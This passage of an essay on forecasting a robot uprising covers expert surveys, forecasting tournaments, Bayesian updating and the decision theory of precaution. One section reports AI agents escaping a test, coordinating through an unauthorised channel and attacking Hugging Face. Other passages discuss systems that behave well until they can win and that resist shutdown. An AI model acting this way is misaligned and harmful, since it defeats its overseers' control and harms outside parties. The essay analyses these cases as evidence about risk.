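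Li and colleagues say that their numbers are not forecasts of AI development, and small changes to the model would remove the explosion. If every improvement takes some fixed time to deploy, even a short one, capability still grows extraordinarily fast but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Real capability could not become infinite anyway. The more durable lesson is that when an event's rate might be very close to zero, the expected wait for it can be infinite even if the event is certain to come eventually. Laplace's rule of succession has this property because it allows for yearly chances arbitrarily close to zero.

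As an explosion approaches, the range of likely dates in this model narrows in months but not relative to the remaining wait. If each improvement doubles capability and ε is known to be 0.39, the remaining wait has a 90% chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current doubling time. That is roughly 10 to 32 months when doublings take 4.5 months, and two to seven months when they take one month. The upper limit is always more than three times the lower one. An agency that needed twelve months to prepare, and wanted a 95% chance of finishing in time, would have to start while doublings still took at least 5.6 months.

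The paper opens with a 1960 attempt to date an event without precedent. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues, writing a month before that date, note that the population is still finite. The forecast failed because population growth stopped following the curve, even though it had centuries of data behind it, which no forecast of an uprising has.

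### How far the disagreement is about timing

People who seem to disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe may partly disagree about when it will. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by asking 22 people to work through their differences in an adversarial collaboration. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

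The two groups' forecasts hardly converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either, because the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

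The institute then asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: human extinction through AI, the loss of half the population because of AI with the wrong goals, and a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10 because of AI. The median estimates were now 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. According to the institute, the concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years.

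The institute had changed the question in two ways, by lengthening the horizon and by adding outcomes much less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the dispute may not be only about dates. If the sceptics' 30% were spread at a constant hazard rate over a thousand years, the rate would be 1 − 0.7^(1/1000), or about 0.036% a year, and the total by 2100 would be about 2.7%. That is more than twenty times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The gap probably has two causes: they thought the danger would be well below its long-run average this century, and much of their 30% was for harms short of existential catastrophe.

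Another of the institute's questions kept the horizon at 2100 but asked about a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group. The sceptics' figure was about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe, but the gap between the groups grew in percentage points. A less extreme outcome therefore doesn't bring the groups together on its own, and the longer horizon must account for a good part of their agreement.

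The dispute about timing was clearest in the answers to a question about power. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, and that it had at least as much power over people as people had over other animals and plants in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Since both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, the sceptics must think that machines could outperform people at nearly all economic work for centuries without taking over from them. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities would matter too, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

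That question comes closer to describing an uprising than the one about existential catastrophe, but it also covers benign cases. A reader named Ryan, commenting on the institute's summary, asked whether the question would include people who chose to defer to AI advisers that really represented their interests, or who gradually turned themselves into artificial minds. Josh Rosenberg and his colleagues at the institute replied that they had added the question because some participants were mainly worried about a takeover, and accepted that it was "highly imperfect".

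Ryan's other objection matters more for estimates of an uprising. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. He thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. In one of his scenarios, machines kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources, still enough to support a very large population. The economy grows rapidly under the machines' control. This would be an uprising, but it would not count towards either the 0.12% or the 20%.

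The institute lists several sources of disagreement that would remain even if the groups agreed on dates: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics also tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics' assumption is largely a view about timing, however, and could lead someone to give a low probability for 2100 while thinking the eventual danger serious. One sceptic wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power".

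### How much the dates depend on the question

Thousands of researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive, but even these estimates change with the wording of the question. In its 2023 survey, as in an earlier one, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to put a year on each milestone and the other half to put a probability on it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers for the milestone of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

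People asked for the year when the event would have a 50% chance of having happened gave a median answer of 20 years ahead. People asked for a probability gave a median of only 30% for 20 years ahead, and did not reach 50% until 40 years ahead. Similar experts therefore date the event to about 2043 or about 2063, depending on whether the questionnaire asks for a year or a probability. One possible explanation is that people imagine the event happening when asked for a year, but remember that it might not happen when asked for a probability.

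A different change of wording had a larger effect. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The survey's published analysis puts the date for tasks at 2047 and the date for occupations at 2116, although the two should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, but these differences seem too small to justify a gap of 69 years. Adamczewski looked at seven academic papers that had cited either result and found that six gave only the earlier date and the seventh gave both.

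Averages of these answers behave much as they do in the mathematics of Li and colleagues. For a 50% chance of automating every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. A few respondents must have entered extremely large numbers, possibly because they meant "never" and the form asked for a number of years. The gap was smaller in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the 50% date had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081. Answers in that survey could be at most 28 years earlier than the median but thousands of years later.

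Dates from different surveys do not move steadily in one direction either.

| When people answered | Milestone | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, AGI conference | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011, Oxford conference | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13, Müller and Bostrom | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2022, AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
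| 2023, AI Impacts | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AGI on its definition, if before 2100 | 2050 |

At face value, the 2026 panel expected AGI later than researchers did in 2012, before nearly all of the progress that has made people take the subject seriously. Much of the gap comes from the definitions. Müller and Bostrom's respondents were asked about a machine that matches a typical worker in most professions, which is far easier to achieve than the panel's standard of beating a top professional in every non-physical occupation. The panelists were also predicting when a majority of their colleagues would agree that AGI had arrived.

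The two AI Impacts surveys are easier to compare, because they asked similar people the same question a year apart. The forecast date for tasks moved 13 years closer, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that the date for all occupations moved 48 years closer, from 2164 to 2116. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys gave respondents a reason to revise their forecasts, but a forecast that can move 48 years in one year is not precise to within a decade. The same review notes that the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power are now in the 2030s, well before the date in the expert survey.

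Müller and Bostrom mention an older suspicion that predictions of human-level AI cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. A date that far away is soon enough to interest people but distant enough that forecasters don't have to defend the details. The median in their own survey was 27 or 28 years ahead, and the LEAP panel's conditional median in 2026 was 24. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, doubted that experts were calibrated well enough for such forecasts to be particularly informative.

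Adamczewski still uses the answers, combining those about tasks with those about occupations. He recommends replacing the single year with two points: a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would also show how much experts disagree, since the middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. In a footnote, he allows that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", because so much of that range comes from how the questions were worded.

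His format would suit an uprising even better, as long as it also included the chance that one never happens. A researcher could give an uprising a 0.5% chance by 2040, 2% by 2100 and 4% ever. She would have no median date, but people could compare her forecast with someone else's, and they could see from her next one whether she had changed her mind about the danger or only about its timing.

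## What can be checked before the event

In September 2026, Heidy Khlaaf objected that nobody can test claims that AI will cause human extinction. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said of scientific claims in a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Ten months earlier, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) had similarly complained that Soares and Yudkowsky's book lacked the evidence its title leads a reader to expect. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since critics say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. One reader replied that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated critics who accept only empirical evidence.

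In the vaguest of the five scenarios Toby Walsh gives in Information Age's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, a superintelligence kills people by a method nobody can foresee. Walsh calls this scenario a "catch-22". Objections to specific methods cannot refute its claim of extinction.

How far Khlaaf's objection applies depends on the claim's wording. An uprising would confirm "AI systems will one day overthrow humanity" and refute "AI systems will never overthrow humanity", but no amount of waiting without one could settle either claim. Adding a date makes both refutable. Soares and Yudkowsky's main claim is about what happens if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods, so testing it directly would mean building that AI, which they want to prevent.

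People can sometimes use calculations to check a claim that is too dangerous to test. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how physicists working on the atomic bomb asked in 1942 whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others compared how fast the reactions could release energy with how fast the air would lose it, and concluded that the fire could not sustain itself. The first bomb test went ahead in 1945. Their method depended on having equations for nuclear reactions in air, and nobody has equivalent ones for what a very capable AI system would do.

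In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a RAND Corporation scientist describes doubting that probability estimates were of much use to policymakers. The scientist's team tried to disprove a hypothesis instead, and a disproof would have meant that AI might pose a real extinction risk. This approach is better than asking people for their "p(doom)", but a failure to disprove the hypothesis is only weak reassurance, because somebody else might succeed later.

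### Why one outcome can't settle a forecast

A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so a forecaster who gives an uprising by 2036 a 10% chance can defend that figure whether or not one happens. Weather forecasters can test their 10% forecasts by collecting several hundred days on which they gave rain that chance and counting how many were wet. Nobody can test forecasts of an uprising this way, because there will never be several hundred comparable cases.

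Forecasts of extinction are also hard to check because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. If humanity survives until 2036, a forecaster who gave extinction by then a 10% chance will have a squared error of 0.01, and one who gave it 0.1% will have an error of 0.000001. The lowest estimate will therefore get the best score anyone can calculate, whatever the true probability was. Forecasts of an uprising that left survivors would not have this problem.

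### Scoring the same people on nearer questions

A partial remedy is to find out who forecasts well on questions that resolve sooner. The 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters included 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of them had resolved, covering AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the 169 participants did.

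AI progressed much faster than both groups had expected. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows are tests of language models on competition mathematics, academic knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
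| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, which helps explain why they were not more accurate overall. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and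 the experts 0.60 million.

Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or improbable events that did not happen. A formula that predicts no change would also be correct about uprisings until the first one happened.

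The institute then divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters gave neither higher nor lower estimates than the rest, and the correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant. Accuracy on the near-term questions therefore does not show whether to believe the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI or the experts' 3%.

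It is also weak evidence that no relationship exists. According to Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, distinguishing good forecasters from lucky ones takes about 100 questions. With 38, luck accounts for much of each person's score and would hide a modest link between skill and opinions about risk. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but her main point is that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The near-term results support her main point better than her view of the superforecasters, who did worse on the AI questions.

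Forecasters had made similar errors before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI scores on tests such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. Someone who predicts test scores well may still misjudge the chance of an uprising. Even the sceptics in the institute's 2023 study expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, so faster progress would mainly change their view of when AI will be that capable.

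The next large set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

### Asking forecasters to predict one another

For questions about 2100, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers would become known. They randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. One group predicted other forecasters' answers, another predicted the outcomes under an ordinary scoring rule, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group.

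An example from the same preprint illustrates the reasoning behind the method. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero, look up a quick figure of 100 million, or do serious research and arrive at 500 million. Each outcome is stable because anyone who answers differently loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and believe that everyone who does it will reach the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

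That last belief is doubtful for AI, because participants in the 2022 tournament researched and argued for months and still disagreed greatly about extinction. A forecaster who wants a good reciprocal score may therefore do better by learning what her colleagues tend to think than by studying AI.

The method also discourages people from using information that others lack. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But adding outsiders to a team won't uncover a company's unpublished test results, so an employee who had seen alarming results would still get the best score by forecasting as if she hadn't.

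### Events on the way

Forecasts of a robot uprising could be checked before the event if forecasters named the events that should come first and said how much each would change their minds. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) also says that a credible forecast should specify which observations would change it. Scripps News shows how little detail forecasts of extinction contain by comparing them with Elon Musk's claim that SpaceX will put people on Mars in five to seven years. Anyone can ask whether SpaceX has a vehicle that could get there.

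Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives an uprising by 2100 a 2% chance, or odds of 2 to 98, which is 1 to 49. The forecaster then learns of an event that was three times as likely to happen if an uprising is coming as if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. The new odds are 3 to 49, and the new probability is 3 ÷ 52, or about 6%. News with a likelihood ratio of 1 would have left the forecast at 2%, however frightening it was. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and would still put it at 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured a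 hundred people. A question about such attacks is therefore no use for testing her forecast.

An event also can't help settle a dispute if both sides think it equally likely. Morris and the institute found that many of the tournament's near-term questions had this problem, because experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about the next few years but disagreed strongly about 2100.

In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked sceptical and concerned forecasters to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds as much as possible. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI systems had dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said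 a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group said it would be less worried if years of progress produced no such finding. Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years, turned out to be poor tests.

Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair of opponents. Part of the reason is that nobody can expect to be moved far in one particular direction. If the man with the 2% estimate thinks there is a 10% chance of a finding that would raise his estimate to 6%, the absence of that finding must lower it to about 1.6%, because 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 1.6% is about 2%. A forecaster is therefore inconsistent if she says that one answer would raise her estimate but the other would not lower it.

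### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face. The White Rabbit Report's *The Hugging Face Incident* gives investigators' figures showing that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack. Almost everyone accepts these facts, but people disagree about what follows from them.

On one reading, the agents met a precondition of a takeover. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* says some researchers fear a form of misalignment in which AI models, with no malicious intent, act without human authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. The agents did at least the first two. The White Rabbit Report, a newsletter, adds that nothing suggests the agents hated anyone or wanted to rebel, and that they didn't need such feelings to act as they did. This fits the theory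 of instrumental convergence, in which a system resists control because resisting helps it complete its task.

The other reading is that people set up the test badly and the agents pursued the narrow goal they had. Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026) quotes several security specialists who blame OpenAI. Martin Boone said it looked like human error, because a properly isolated test should have no physical connection to the internet. Jake Williams called it a huge failure of control. Playtech's *Agenții OpenAI au atacat Hugging Face, dar nu s-au răzvrătit* ("OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but did not revolt") points out that OpenAI deliberately reduced the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents went to Hugging Face because it might hold information about the test they were trying to pass. Higgins (2026),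 in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames the alarm on people's readiness to repeat the industry's stories about how powerful its products are.

These readings are partly compatible. A badly isolated test explains how the agents could get out, but not why they then attacked another company. Human error is hardly a reassuring explanation, since P. W. Singer's list of preconditions for an uprising includes people failing to install working controls. If OpenAI is to blame, the incident is weaker evidence about machines but adds to the evidence about the people who make them.

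People disagree about the likelihood ratio, especially its denominator, which is the probability of a break-in like this if no uprising ever comes. The example below uses invented figures for the probability of such an incident by the end of 2026, for three people who all start at 2% for an uprising by 2100.

| Opinion of the incident | Probability if an uprising is coming | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
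|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that can be kept under control would rarely do this | 90% | 30% | 3 | 5.8% |
| Careless testing would produce this anyway | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 2.2% |
| Early scares make people take precautions in time | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 1.5% |

All three accept what happened in July and apply Bayes' rule correctly. Someone who had predicted this kind of break-in for years should also change her mind very little, because she already expected it. The experts who would learn most are those who thought agents would stay within their instructions even when a test left them a way out.

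The two readings would have been easier to tell apart if the agents had fought an engineer's attempt to shut them down, or had broken out of a test that outside specialists had judged secure. A narrow goal and a careless test would explain either event less well. More incidents of the same kind add less evidence than people may think. A reader who tripled her odds for each of three break-ins would raise her probability from 2% to 36%. If one company's lax testing caused all three, most of that increase would come from counting the same evidence more than once.

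An uprising would also take much more than a break-in. Davila Montenegro writes that evidence that a system could contribute to a cyberattack cannot by itself establish the probability of extinction, because the system would still have to defeat other safeguards and then eliminate humanity. An uprising requires less than extinction, but the agents in July did not show that machines could keep power stations and chip factories running against human resistance.

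### What a quiet year shows

Each year without an uprising is also evidence, and Bayes' rule shows which forecasts it counts against. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a particular forecast and 50% to the view that no uprising will ever happen. If the forecast assumes the same risk every year (a constant hazard rate), years without an uprising change her credence in it as follows.

| Forecast of an uprising | Chance it gives a quiet first year | Her credence after one quiet year | After ten |
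|---|---|---|---|
| 70% within three years | 67% | 40% | 2% |
| 10% within ten years | 99% | 49.7% | 47% |
| 2% by 2100 | 99.97% | 49.99% | 49.9% |

The first forecast puts trouble soon, so a quiet year would be surprising if it were right, and a quiet decade would almost refute it. The third forecast and the view that there will be no uprising predict nearly the same thing for any one year, so a year's observation can hardly distinguish them. A quiet 2027 would not count against the view that machines will be harmless until 2060 and very dangerous afterwards.

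Some recent warnings are near enough to be tested, at least in part. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned on 12 September 2026 that AI agents working together might seize control of much of the internet in the next six to 12 months. It will be clear by September 2027 whether they have. But he described this as a possibility, so if it does not happen, that will count against him only to the extent that he thought it probable. Paul Christiano's warning about the "very near term", which Chivers reported, has neither a probability nor a date, so it could be repeated every year without being proved wrong.

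Some people who fear an uprising reply that a year without incidents is not reassuring, because a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win. If they are right, the likelihood ratio of such a year is close to 1, so it is little evidence either way. But their view makes the July break-in harder to explain, since a system waiting until it could win would have stayed where it was. They can answer that present systems are not yet clever enough to hide, and that incidents will become rarer as systems improve. Engineers who think they are solving the problem also expect incidents to become rarer, so counting incidents won't show which group is right.

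## When an unlikely catastrophe justifies action

In October 2026 Yossi Mekelberg, a professor of international relations, pointed out in Arab News that people respond to the same probability differently depending on what they stand to lose. Someone who hears of a 10% chance of rain may well leave the umbrella at home. Evan Hubinger had given a similar figure for the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade, and Mekelberg thought this was at the very least a reason to stop and assess the risks.

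A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose carrying an umbrella is as annoying as losing $1 and getting wet is as bad as losing $5. Carrying it is then worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 1/5, or 20%. If rain would ruin a $1,000 suit, it is worthwhile at any chance above 0.1%. In general, a precaution that costs C and removes a fraction r of the probability p of losing L is worth taking when

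p × r × L > C, or p > C ÷ (r × L)

The right-hand side of the second formula is the break-even probability. For an umbrella, r is 1 because it keeps the rain off completely. Nobody has a precaution that protects completely against a robot uprising, so anyone who uses the formula has to estimate r as well as p.

When an action can't reduce the risk of a catastrophe, even a frightening probability may have little effect on whether the action is worthwhile. The Irish Times asked whether someone who believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030 should still invest in a pension, and noted that the chance of survival is almost 90%. Not investing wouldn't make extinction less likely. The possibility of extinction lowers the pension's expected value by only about a tenth, and the saver will need something to live on in the other nine cases out of ten.

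### Expected value

The umbrella calculation is an example of choosing by expected value. A person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. This method requires a numerical estimate of each outcome's probability.

Suppose the chance that an uprising will kill everyone is 0.1%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that is 8.3 million expected deaths. A safety programme that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it to 0.09% and save 830,000 expected lives. If the programme cost $10 billion, each life would cost about $12,000. A government that was willing to spend $1 million to save a life on the roads should fund the programme unless it thought the original risk was below about 1 in 83,000.

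The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports similar reasoning behind a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, whose advisory panel he joined. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction from AI by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%, because removing 0.1% of a 5% risk would save only 415,000 lives in expectation. Someone who thinks the whole risk is below 0.1% can't accept the eight million figure, since the risk couldn't fall by 0.1 percentage points.

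Estimating r is often harder than estimating p. A reader commenting at AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter where Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on AI risk estimates, used asteroids as an example. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the probability of extinction from one would be about zero, but people would still need to prepare. A forecaster therefore has to estimate what the probability would be without the precaution. The reader doubted that anyone could do this for AI, because companies already try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Another reader replied that people separate safety from function all the time. That seems right for a particular measure, such as an outside inspection, but few people who state a p(doom) say which precautions they have assumed.

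Expected value is hard to use as a guide when a very large loss has a very small probability. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out with all the atoms in the universe. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but however small a probability the victim gives it, the number of lives can be large enough to outweigh it, so by expected value he should pay.

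Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this into a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun. The mugger gets Pascal to agree that magic powers are possible. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will keep a promise to use them at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for Pascal's wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days (1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion), less the one Pascal gives up. Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

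*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests treating some probabilities as too low to care about, but small risks add up. A government that ignored every risk below one in a million could ignore a thousand separate risks of 0.9 in a million each, a combined risk of about 0.09%.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that similar problems arise even for people who reject expected value. In their example, a man who is sure of ten more good years trades them for a 99.9% chance of a thousand times as many. He is then offered more trades, each of which makes the prize a thousand times larger and multiplies his chance of getting it by 0.999. If he keeps accepting, after 20,000 trades he will have exchanged a certainty for a chance of about one in 500 million. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness. The alternative, which they call timidity,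 is to refuse at some point and give up an enormously better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk.

The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* rejects the common criticism that worrying about an AI takeover is a Pascal's mugging, because the term requires a very small probability as well as high stakes. Neither Hubinger's 10% nor even 0.1% is small enough. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that "extremely unlikely" can mean anything from 2% to 0.0001%. People insure their houses against fires when the probability is at the upper end of that range, but he thought it reasonable to ignore the possibility of a vengeful God at the lower end.

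### Precaution

A precautionary rule calls for action against a catastrophe once it is credibly possible, without waiting for an estimate of its probability. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 were a precaution of this kind. Sherman Kent wanted the word "possible" to prompt contingency plans, which are also precautions of this kind.

"Credible" has to exclude some threats, or the rule would require action against the mugger's. A test such as Joel Katzav's, which requires known mechanisms, easily excludes magic powers, but a robot uprising only partly passes it.

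Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they argue that it needs a stronger justification than a response to harm that has already happened, because it restricts people without clear evidence that the harm will come. They would require an even stronger justification if the restrictions fall on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if the government bypasses its normal procedures. They give the example of encryption software, which the US government once restricted because it might help criminals. The government even opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A permanent loss of human power would be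 far worse than anything encryption threatened, but the example shows that precautions can prevent large benefits without anyone noticing at the time.

A rule that forbids any option with a credible chance of catastrophe is no help in choosing when every option carries such a chance. In September 2026, Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that a journalist had asked President Trump whether he worried about human extinction from AI. He said he did not, and that he was concerned about the "very bad position" the United States would be in if it failed to win the AI race. Suppose an American pause would let a less careful country build the most powerful systems first, and that those systems might then escape control. Both pausing and continuing could then lead to an uprising, so the rule would forbid both.

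Pascal's original wager, that it is rational to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has a similar difficulty. Yudkowsky mentions the usual objection that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, so the infinite rewards cancel out. Rival AI catastrophes needn't cancel out, because one may be much more probable than the other. But deciding which is more probable requires the comparison that the precautionary rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

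She could instead compare how bad the two outcomes are. That answers the president's argument if losing the race would only weaken the economy, because extinction, unlike a weak economy, is permanent. It doesn't help if both choices might lead to an uprising.

### Robust choice

A government can look for measures that do reasonably well whichever estimate is right. This approach, called robust choice, requires a range of probabilities or a set of scenarios.

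The economist and journalist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives a reason to prefer scenarios. He retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's book on scenario planning about a large maker of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, and their forecast may have been perfectly accurate, but they had not thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two governments that both expected a 5% chance of an uprising would need different defences if one expected it to start with hacked power grids and the other with a company's own research agents.

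In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. These "no regret" measures include early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, compulsory incident reporting, and more technical expertise in government. Their 2026 essay adds closer screening of orders for synthetic biological material and better computer security for hospitals, schools and power grids, which would be useful even if every attacker were human.

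Some decisions have no option of this kind. The table below compares the $10 billion safety programme with a hypothetical long international pause in AI development, which would cost $20 trillion and remove a quarter of the risk that an uprising kills everyone. Each figure in the table is the value of the expected lives saved, at $1 million per life, minus the cost.

| Chance that an uprising kills everyone | Safety programme | Pause |
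|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | gain of $0.8 trillion | loss of $17.9 trillion |
| 1% | gain of $8.3 trillion | gain of $0.75 trillion |
| 10% | gain of $83 trillion | gain of $187.5 trillion |

The programme is worth its cost in every row. The pause would be a very expensive mistake if the probability is 0.1%, but if it is 10%, failing to pause would be even more expensive.

Decision theorists sometimes handle such cases by minimising regret, the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded. If the only choice is whether to pause, the greatest possible regret is $17.9 trillion from pausing and $187.5 trillion from not pausing, so a government that wanted to avoid the larger regret would pause. If its range had ended at 1% instead of 10%, the greatest regret from not pausing would have been only $0.75 trillion, and it would not have paused. The decision depends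 on the top of the range, which is one of the hardest figures to justify.

Narayanan and Kapoor see this conflict in the decision to release powerful AI models for anyone to download. They think this makes society safer if AI is a normal technology, because it spreads control among many people. If AI might become an uncontrollable superintelligence, releasing models makes AI harder to contain. They expect compromise to fail, and recommend that governments cautiously promote open models for now while preparing to change course. This advice is reasonable for policies that governments can reverse, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it.

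### Restricting AI development

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has good grounds for the estimates. They therefore advise governments to adopt policies that are compatible with a wide range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", and not to restrict AI development based on the existing estimates. They point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would seem to justify stopping development altogether.

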